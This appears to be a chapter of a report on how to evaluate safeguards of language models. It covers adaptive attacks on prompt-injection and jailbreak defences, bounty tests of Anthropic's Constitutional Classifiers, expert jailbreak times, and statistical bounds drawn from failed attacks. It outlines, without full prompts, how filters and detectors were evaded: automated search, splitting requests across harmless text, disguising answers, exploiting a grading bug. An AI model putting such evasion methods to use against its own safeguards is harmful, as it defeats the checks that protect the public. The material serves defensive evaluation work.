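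The company should repeat the check whenever the defence changes. The attack on the 2021 training method was a kind of PGD attack that had worked on many other models, but it found only 4% of the planted examples in the model its designers wanted to evaluate.

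## Adaptive attackers and human red teams against language models

Gradient search usually finds changes to an image that make a classifier fail, unless the defence masks its gradients. No attack on language models is as dependable, so test results depend even more on who or what writes the attacks. A defence that looks almost perfect against one attacker may be useless against another.

### Why text is hard to search

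Gradient search changes an image in small steps, but a prompt consists of tokens, which can only be replaced whole. The model converts each token to a list of numbers, and an algorithm can calculate how to change those numbers to help the attacker, but the result rarely matches a real token. Switching to the nearest real token may lose the whole gain, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the answer.

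Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite a well-known gradient attack that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to choose a string of only 20 tokens. They consider such attacks still unreliable and generally recommend methods that write and revise ordinary text. Experts working by trial and error routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models, whereas simple algorithms attack image classifiers far better than any person could.

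It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model is getting closer to success. One refusal looks much like another, so a search has little to guide it towards a better attempt. Attackers often use a second model to score near misses, but an automated attacker may learn to exploit the score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker found a trick that earned high scores but gave no information about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

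### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues presented the results at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose an attack, score the result, keep what looks promising and try again:

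- The gradient attacker calculates which tokens to replace.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes an attack, sees the response and its score, and revises the attack over five rounds. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.
- The search attacker keeps a pool of attacks and asks a language model to write new versions of some of them. Another model rates the results from 1 to 10. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
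- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers used whichever attackers they expected to do best against each defence, so the study does not compare all four on equal terms.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while its documents and messages contain text meant to divert it. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third defence, RPO, uses an algorithm to find a protective prompt. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attacker 96% of the time.

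Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate of 2% rose to 96% under search. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed, but generating new attacks throughout training helped.

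Four of the defences are filters, separate models that look for injected instructions. The search attacker got past three of them at least 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether each input stops a model from repeating a secret key. The reinforcement-learning attacker evaded this check and got the protected model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task, and flags a possible injection if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On one model, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Anyone can read that description in the published paper, so by Kerckhoffs's principle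 the 95% figure is the relevant one.

The table shows AgentDojo results for two of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested with these defences. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
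|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. A developer who tested any of these defences on GPT-5 Mini with the static attack would have measured a 0% success rate and could easily have credited the defence.

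The success rate of more than 95% against the two prompting defences does not hold for GPT-5 Mini, where search succeeded 47% and 69% of the time. Spotlighting may therefore have given that model some protection. This is uncertain because the researchers ran each search only once and found that results varied widely between runs. They expect a larger search budget to produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too.

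People as a group did much better than the search attacker, but a single automated search did about as well as a committed contestant. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attacker succeeded on 69%. Hundreds of people may have tried each combination, though, and the search attacker had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search attacker beat the other two.

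Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix an agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them are certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore an attack, but not against designs that restrict what an agent can do.

### Agents under repeated attack

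Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, the attacker is an AI model that reads the defending model's replies and changes its approach over up to 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier attempts. Across 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

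Some of this increase may come from making more attempts. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. To measure the value of adapting, an evaluator would need to compare 15 connected rounds with 15 separate first attempts. Separating the effects of repetition and adaptation matters less for an acceptance decision, because a real attacker can do both and a test that stops after one attempt misses both.

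AI agents now devise their own attacks, and the ones they devised in this benchmark had little in common with those in existing collections. Three agents together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so an evaluator who relied on one agent could miss more than half of what the three would find.

Jain and colleagues also show that a model with a low average attack success rate can still be weak in a particular scenario. Overall, attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). In one scenario, however, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The numbers of trials were small, but the 95% confidence intervals, 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4, do not overlap. A company whose product resembles that scenario should give this result more weight than the average.

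### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Developers also report how long people have tried to break a safeguard. The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on them. One filter checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

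The tests looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. A non-expert attempting a complicated process needs many reliable answers, so a jailbreak that yields only one is much less useful.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. It told participants how the system was designed and gave them ten forbidden questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the model answered with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Participants could revise a report once, after learning which answers had met that standard.

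Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate is based on usage logs and self-reported hours, which may be exaggerated. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in the required detail, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an unprotected model's answers, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

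Many of the more successful reports exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. One report appeared to answer everything, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter detected a problem. They conclude that testers need to attack the whole deployed system as well as the filter, which is fair because a customer would have received the forbidden text whichever component was at fault.

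This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for a usable product. A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and a buyer cannot assume the result holds for the later version, which blocks much less.

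Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system guarded by the same technique, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, its result would have looked much like the first test's.

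*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had shown that attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer could not recognize it. The new filter checks the question and answer together. To save compute, a lightweight first stage checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second stage that uses more compute.

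Anthropic ran bounty tests on four versions, using eight questions. It counted an attack as a serious break if the model answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if the model answered all eight to that standard.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Breaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first |
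|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers found one serious break in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of the four. The final version clearly reduces refusals and computation, but it is not clearly more robust than the two middle versions. At the second version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two breaks on average, so finding one is unremarkable. The questions, the rewards and the model behind the filters also changed between some of the tests.

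The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the most useful result for judging this kind of evidence, because it shows that a bounty can miss a weakness that exists. The same kind of bounty also found no universal jailbreak in the final version, which is some evidence that it resists attackers like the bounty hunters, but very little evidence that it resists experts with automated tools.

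A jailbreak can also succeed but make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on a test of hard science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had evaded the earlier filters to these questions, its score fell to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An evaluator who records only whether the model answered would treat both attacks as equally dangerous, and as dangerous as having no safeguards.

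### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the first model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the second. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

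A publicly known attack broke the first model, while the second required a new one. The 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects the extra time it takes to invent an attack instead of looking one up. If somebody had published the second attack, the next person might also have needed only minutes. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that when a model complies with a request, its answer may still be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

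Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". His talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer who advertises the longest time is describing the best-defended part of the product, and accepting the model for another use would require a separate test.

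More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. A buyer therefore has little reason to expect a newer, more capable model to be safer unless its developer has also improved the defences around it.

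The institute's testers have continued to break safeguards. They broke those on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated method, which took months to develop, defeated safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human testing.

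### What hours and prizes measure

The 4,720 hours were spread over 183 people, an average of about 26 hours each, and many of them probably tried the same familiar ideas. The one serious break in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers took 30 hours to find. A contest can therefore accumulate thousands of hours without many people working long enough to be likely to find a difficult attack. The number of people who worked for at least 30 or 100 hours would be more informative than the total.

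Total hours also combine very different levels of skill. Gray Swan, the security company that tested Beam, ran a public contest in November 2026 with 4,508 participants. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 1,179 of them (26%) broke at least one model. An hour from one of the others is weak evidence about what an expert could do. But a novice may need much longer to do what an expert does in seven hours, so most people who would misuse a model may still be unable to break one that the institute breaks in an afternoon.

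**Prizes affect both who takes part and what they look for.** Prizes totaled $95,000 in the first test, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and $55,000 in the public challenge, or about $15 per hour. These are averages, and most participants in the challenge earned nothing. Experts who can earn more elsewhere may not take part, while an attacker who expects to profit from a jailbreak, or who has a political motive, may work much longer. In the first test, Anthropic paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had no financial reason to improve an answer beyond that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

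The rules can also distort success rates. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions against one undefended model succeeded, but 23.8% succeeded on the same task when a filter protected that model. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Contestants earned more for shorter attacks, so anyone who found a working attack had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each could count as another success. The percentage of submissions that succeed is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to find the first successful attack.

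Testers usually have different access from real attackers. Some of the differences help testers, and others help attackers. The public challenge had an automated grader that told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, though in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Testers may have accounts that the company has agreed not to ban, as the institute did when it developed its automated method. The institute expects that ordinary accounts sending so many suspicious requests would probably lose access. However, a real attacker has no deadline and can buy new accounts or wait for someone else to publish a method.

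A developer who cites human testing as evidence of robustness should therefore report who the testers were, what they knew, how much they could earn and for what results, and how long the most persistent tester worked. Some evaluators try to measure different kinds of effort on one scale. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the dollar cost of a jailbreak.

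### Public indices of safeguards

Few customers can afford a red team, so many will look at a public ranking. The existing rankings measure different things. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

Gray Swan collects attacks in public contests and uses them to test each new model. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, which could take only an afternoon. The attacks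 also come from contests against other models, so someone who studied GPT-6.2 Astra in particular might do better.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index in December 2026. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one that uses "common adversarial techniques", and more sophisticated techniques will follow. The score rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything cannot come first, but a model can rise in the ranking without becoming harder to attack. The company tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without safety filters, because an attacker running such a model could remove them. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. A large difference between an open-weight and a proprietary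 model may therefore come from the filters around the proprietary one.

Static tests rank models more fairly than adaptive ones because every model faces the same attacks. For one of its test sets, Scale Labs had testers write 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any particular model, so as not to favour one over another. But a real attacker targets a particular model, so a test built this way is weaker than the real threat.

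A poor score on a static index is a good reason to reject a model, because anyone could repeat known attacks. A good score rules out only attackers who reuse those attacks unchanged. For example, no static attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while 75% of searches did. Evaluators can therefore use an index to decide which models to test adaptively, but not as a substitute for adaptive testing.

Scores can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next, apparently because developers keep adjusting the systems around the models. A customer who relies on last month's ranking may be buying a product that has kept its name but whose safeguards have since become stricter or looser.

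## What can be inferred statistically from attacks that fail

Suppose a tester attacks a chatbot 1,000 times and every attack fails. The true success rate may be zero, but it could also be one in 2,000, because a rate that low would produce no successes in 1,000 attempts about 61% of the time. A statistical bound shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

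(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failed attacks, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3%. To lower it to one in a million, the tester needs about three million failures in a row. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many failures, since the bound is then about 4.6/n, where n is the number of failed attacks.

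The 95% describes the method. Whatever the true success rate is, a tester who follows the rule has at most a 5% chance of getting a bound below it. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this chatbot's rate is under 0.3%. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of this kind of evidence decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. By the rule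 of three, demonstrating the required rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, and no copy could fail during the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and has watched the system run for t₀ hours, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

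t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million. That observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will last a million hours.

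IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run without failure for a new period before we can be confident in it. The same applies to a chatbot patched after a successful jailbreak, although the developer can store the attacks that failed earlier and rerun them with little effort.

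Language models have one advantage over flight computers in testing, because an attack may take only seconds and testers can run many at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 days. Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 collected 5.7 million attempts in under two weeks. If they had all failed, the rule of three would have put the success rate below about one in two million.

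Of the attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and they were plainly not independent trials with equal chances. At that rate, a participant who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 6% chance of finding nothing, yet 74% of participants found nothing. Either most of them gave up very early or success depended heavily on who was trying. A large number of attempts may therefore contain much less information than the formula assumes, especially if most of them are rewordings of the same bad idea.

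### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, applied this kind of statistics to jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 10⁸ valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers ran all 1,500 against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

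The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and the harmful purpose of the other half was more explicit. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

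Running every attack on every request to every model would have taken more than two million conversations. The researchers therefore screened the attacks, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the attack on eight requests, and drop it unless it works on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and drop any that work on fewer than 12.
3. Run the rest on all 72 requests, and accept those that work on at least 54.

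The first screen rejects few effective attacks. With a perfect judge, an attack that works on 75% of requests would succeed on at least four out of eight about 97% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
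| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of the random pool that works. The pool contains at least 10⁸ combinations, so 300,000 or more could still work. Random sampling can show that working attacks are rare, but it is impractical for showing that there are none. If only one of 10⁸ combinations worked, a tester would have to try 95 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

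The figure of 300,000 is approximate because the sample was not perfectly uniform. Each attack is built around one of 23 blocks that can carry the harmful request, and the researchers divided the sample evenly among these blocks, so each got only about 43 random attacks. If all 43 attacks for a block fail, the upper bound on the success rate of attacks built around it is about 7%.

Finding no successes among the 500 expert-chosen attacks gives a separate bound of 0.6% for attacks that this red-teamer would construct in the same way. Pooling the two samples to claim a bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, would be a mistake because the 1,500 attacks don't come from a single population.

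### How the choice of attacks changes the answer

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 successes in 1,000 attacks give a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 2.8%. The red-teamer's success rate of 46.2% is far above that range. The interval is correct for attacks drawn at random from the pool, but the red-teamer consistently included blocks that had worked before and left out those that seemed likely to fail. Expert selection raised the share of universal jailbreaks about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

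A smaller random test could have been badly misleading. With a true rate of 1.8%, a tester who tried 100 random attacks on Gemini would have had a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3% on that rate, even though an expert could break the model with nearly half of their attacks.

Random selection was much better at showing *where* a model is weak. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the rank correlation between the random and expert success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An evaluator with little money could therefore use random attacks to decide which domains an expert should examine.

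Neither sample included adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because searching against a live model is expensive. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore least informative about the attackers most likely to break them. According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, which let the model carry out long hacking tasks as an agent. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested only ordinary conversations, but a buyer who had seen only FAR.AI's zero could easily have overestimated the model's robustness.

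### Errors by the automated judge

Butler and Finelli observe that a tester also has to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it. FAR.AI used a language model to score each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the response passed all three checks.

Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful responses as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

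These misses can keep effective attacks below the 75% threshold. An attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, so it would usually fail to qualify. To average 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. In biology the judge missed 33% of real successes, so even a perfect attack would be expected to score only 67%. Expert-chosen attacks did produce ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss fewer successes with some attacks than with others. Still, random selection found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the judge's misses may be part of the reason.

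A tester can adjust the bound for working attacks that the test misses. If the procedure detects only a share d of the attacks that truly meet the threshold, the 95% upper bound on their share of the pool after n failures is about 3/(dn). If d is one half, the bound after 1,000 failures is 0.6%, or 600,000 working attacks in a pool of 100 million.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses don't affect comparisons between models, since its miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). However, both models are easy to break. The researchers also checked 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after a second look they found no successful attacks, so they couldn't calculate a miss rate. How often the judge misses a successful attack on a robust model is therefore unknown.

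The first round of labelling marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as successes, but the judge had flagged none of them. Reviewers who re-examined the five without knowing the earlier verdicts decided that none qualified.

### Two ways to price a jailbreak

FAR.AI also expresses robustness in dollars, using two easily confused measures. One is the average spend per find, the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For random selection, this was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

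The other is the expected cost of a first find. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and finding ten versions of the same trick is not as good as finding ten different ones. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who picks candidates at random, screens each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on a total of 103. That number is large enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with reasonable reliability. The expected cost is then the product of four quantities:

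- the average price of one attempt
- the average number of attempts spent on each candidate
- the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before one is confirmed
- a correction that raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates pass the screen. The attacker spends eight attempts on every candidate and another 95 on each one that passes, an average of 17.5 attempts, or about 88 cents, per candidate. If one candidate in 100 is good enough to be confirmed, the expected cost of the search is about $88. If the successful attacks are similar enough to require multiplying by a correction of 1.5, the expected cost is about $131.

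The table gives FAR.AI's estimates for this attacker and for one who skips the screen and runs the full test on every candidate.

| Model | Attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Screens first | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5 | No screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screens first | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
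| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

Grok's weakest domain depends on the measure used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber the weakest, with an average spend of $24 per find. By the expected cost of a first find, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. One possible explanation is that many of the successful cyber attacks resembled each other, which makes the average spend look low but raises the expected cost. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so the choice of measure matters more for comparing domains than for comparing suppliers.

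Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, the formula would divide by zero, so they applied the rule of three and calculated the cost as if about three of the candidates had worked. This gives the published bound of more than $14,200.

This number is the same in all 12 combinations of model and domain where random selection found nothing, including biology for both Grok and Gemini, so it can't show that one is safer than another. It is also a bound on the *average* cost. If working attacks were just common enough for the average to be $14,200, an attacker who gave up after spending $1,420 would still have about a 10% chance of success.

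The estimate covers what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools would pay for queries. It leaves out wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts, which would make an attack more expensive. It also assumes that the attacker selects at random, and one who chose as well as FAR.AI's red-teamer might pay much less.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is an acceptance criterion based on this test. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably elicits operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Every defence needed to meet the standard is publicly described, and several developers already use such defences in their products.

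Like other static tests, the standard is more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to any attack outside the pool and to up to 0.3% of those inside it. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

The results also changed between versions. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that expert selection had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many in every other domain.

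### Estimating the worst case from a sample

The rule of three uses only the number of failed attacks. Other methods also measure how close those attacks came to succeeding, and extrapolate from that to untried attacks.

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018, estimates how far an image must move before the classifier's answer changes. Like the certifier that Murray examined, it divides the top class's lead by L, the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. The certifier uses an L that is certain to be large enough, while CLEVER estimates L from a sample:

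1. Choose many random points near the image, in batches.
2. At each point, measure how steeply the lead changes, and keep the steepest value in each batch.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. This is a family of curves that statisticians use for quantities such as the highest flood in a century.
4. Take the curve's upper limit as L.

Suppose the lead is 2.0, the steepest slope in any batch is 3.6 and the fitted curve has an upper limit of 4.0. CLEVER's score is then 2.0/4.0, or 0.5. But if the slope reaches 10 in a small region that contains no sampled points, the distance that L would guarantee is only 2.0/10, or 0.2.

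CLEVER was attractive because it works on networks too large for most proof methods and doesn't depend on any particular attack. But Goodfellow objected the same year that an estimate of a lower bound isn't a lower bound, and that gradient masking can make the estimate far too high. The rounding defence described earlier, for example, makes the slope zero at nearly every random point, so CLEVER would produce a large estimate of how far the image can safely move.

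Weng and colleagues responded by combining CLEVER with a method that replaces the step hiding the gradient with a smooth approximation. This helps when the tester knows which step to replace. Using CLEVER therefore takes some of the same skill as an adaptive attack, so a high score from an unskilled tester is weak evidence of robustness.

### Success over repeated attempts

For chatbots, evaluators usually extrapolate from a few attempts to many. In Gray Swan's November contest, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, a 0.3% rate would give a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

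This simple formula fails when some requests are much easier than others. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half 0.1%. Then 100 attempts would succeed on nearly all the easy requests but only about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall, and even 1,000 attempts would succeed on only 82% overall. If every request instead had the average chance of about 5%, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 99%.

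Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this kind of growth in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by sending a model thousands of slightly altered copies of each request. With 10,000 copies, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now old models. The overall success rate A after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−ln A = aN⁻ᵇ

The tester fits the constants a and b to the data. For example, suppose attacks succeed on 20% of requests after 100 attempts and on 45% after 1,000. The left-hand side falls from 1.61 to 0.80, a factor of about 0.50. If it falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts increases tenfold, the success rate will be 67% after 10,000 attempts and 82% after 100,000.

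Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) later explained the power law. On any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over requests, it falls more slowly because a few requests have very low chances of success. A forecast therefore depends most on these requests, about which a short test reveals least. If the attack can never succeed on some of them, the average success rate will level off below 100%, and a small sample may not reveal this in advance.

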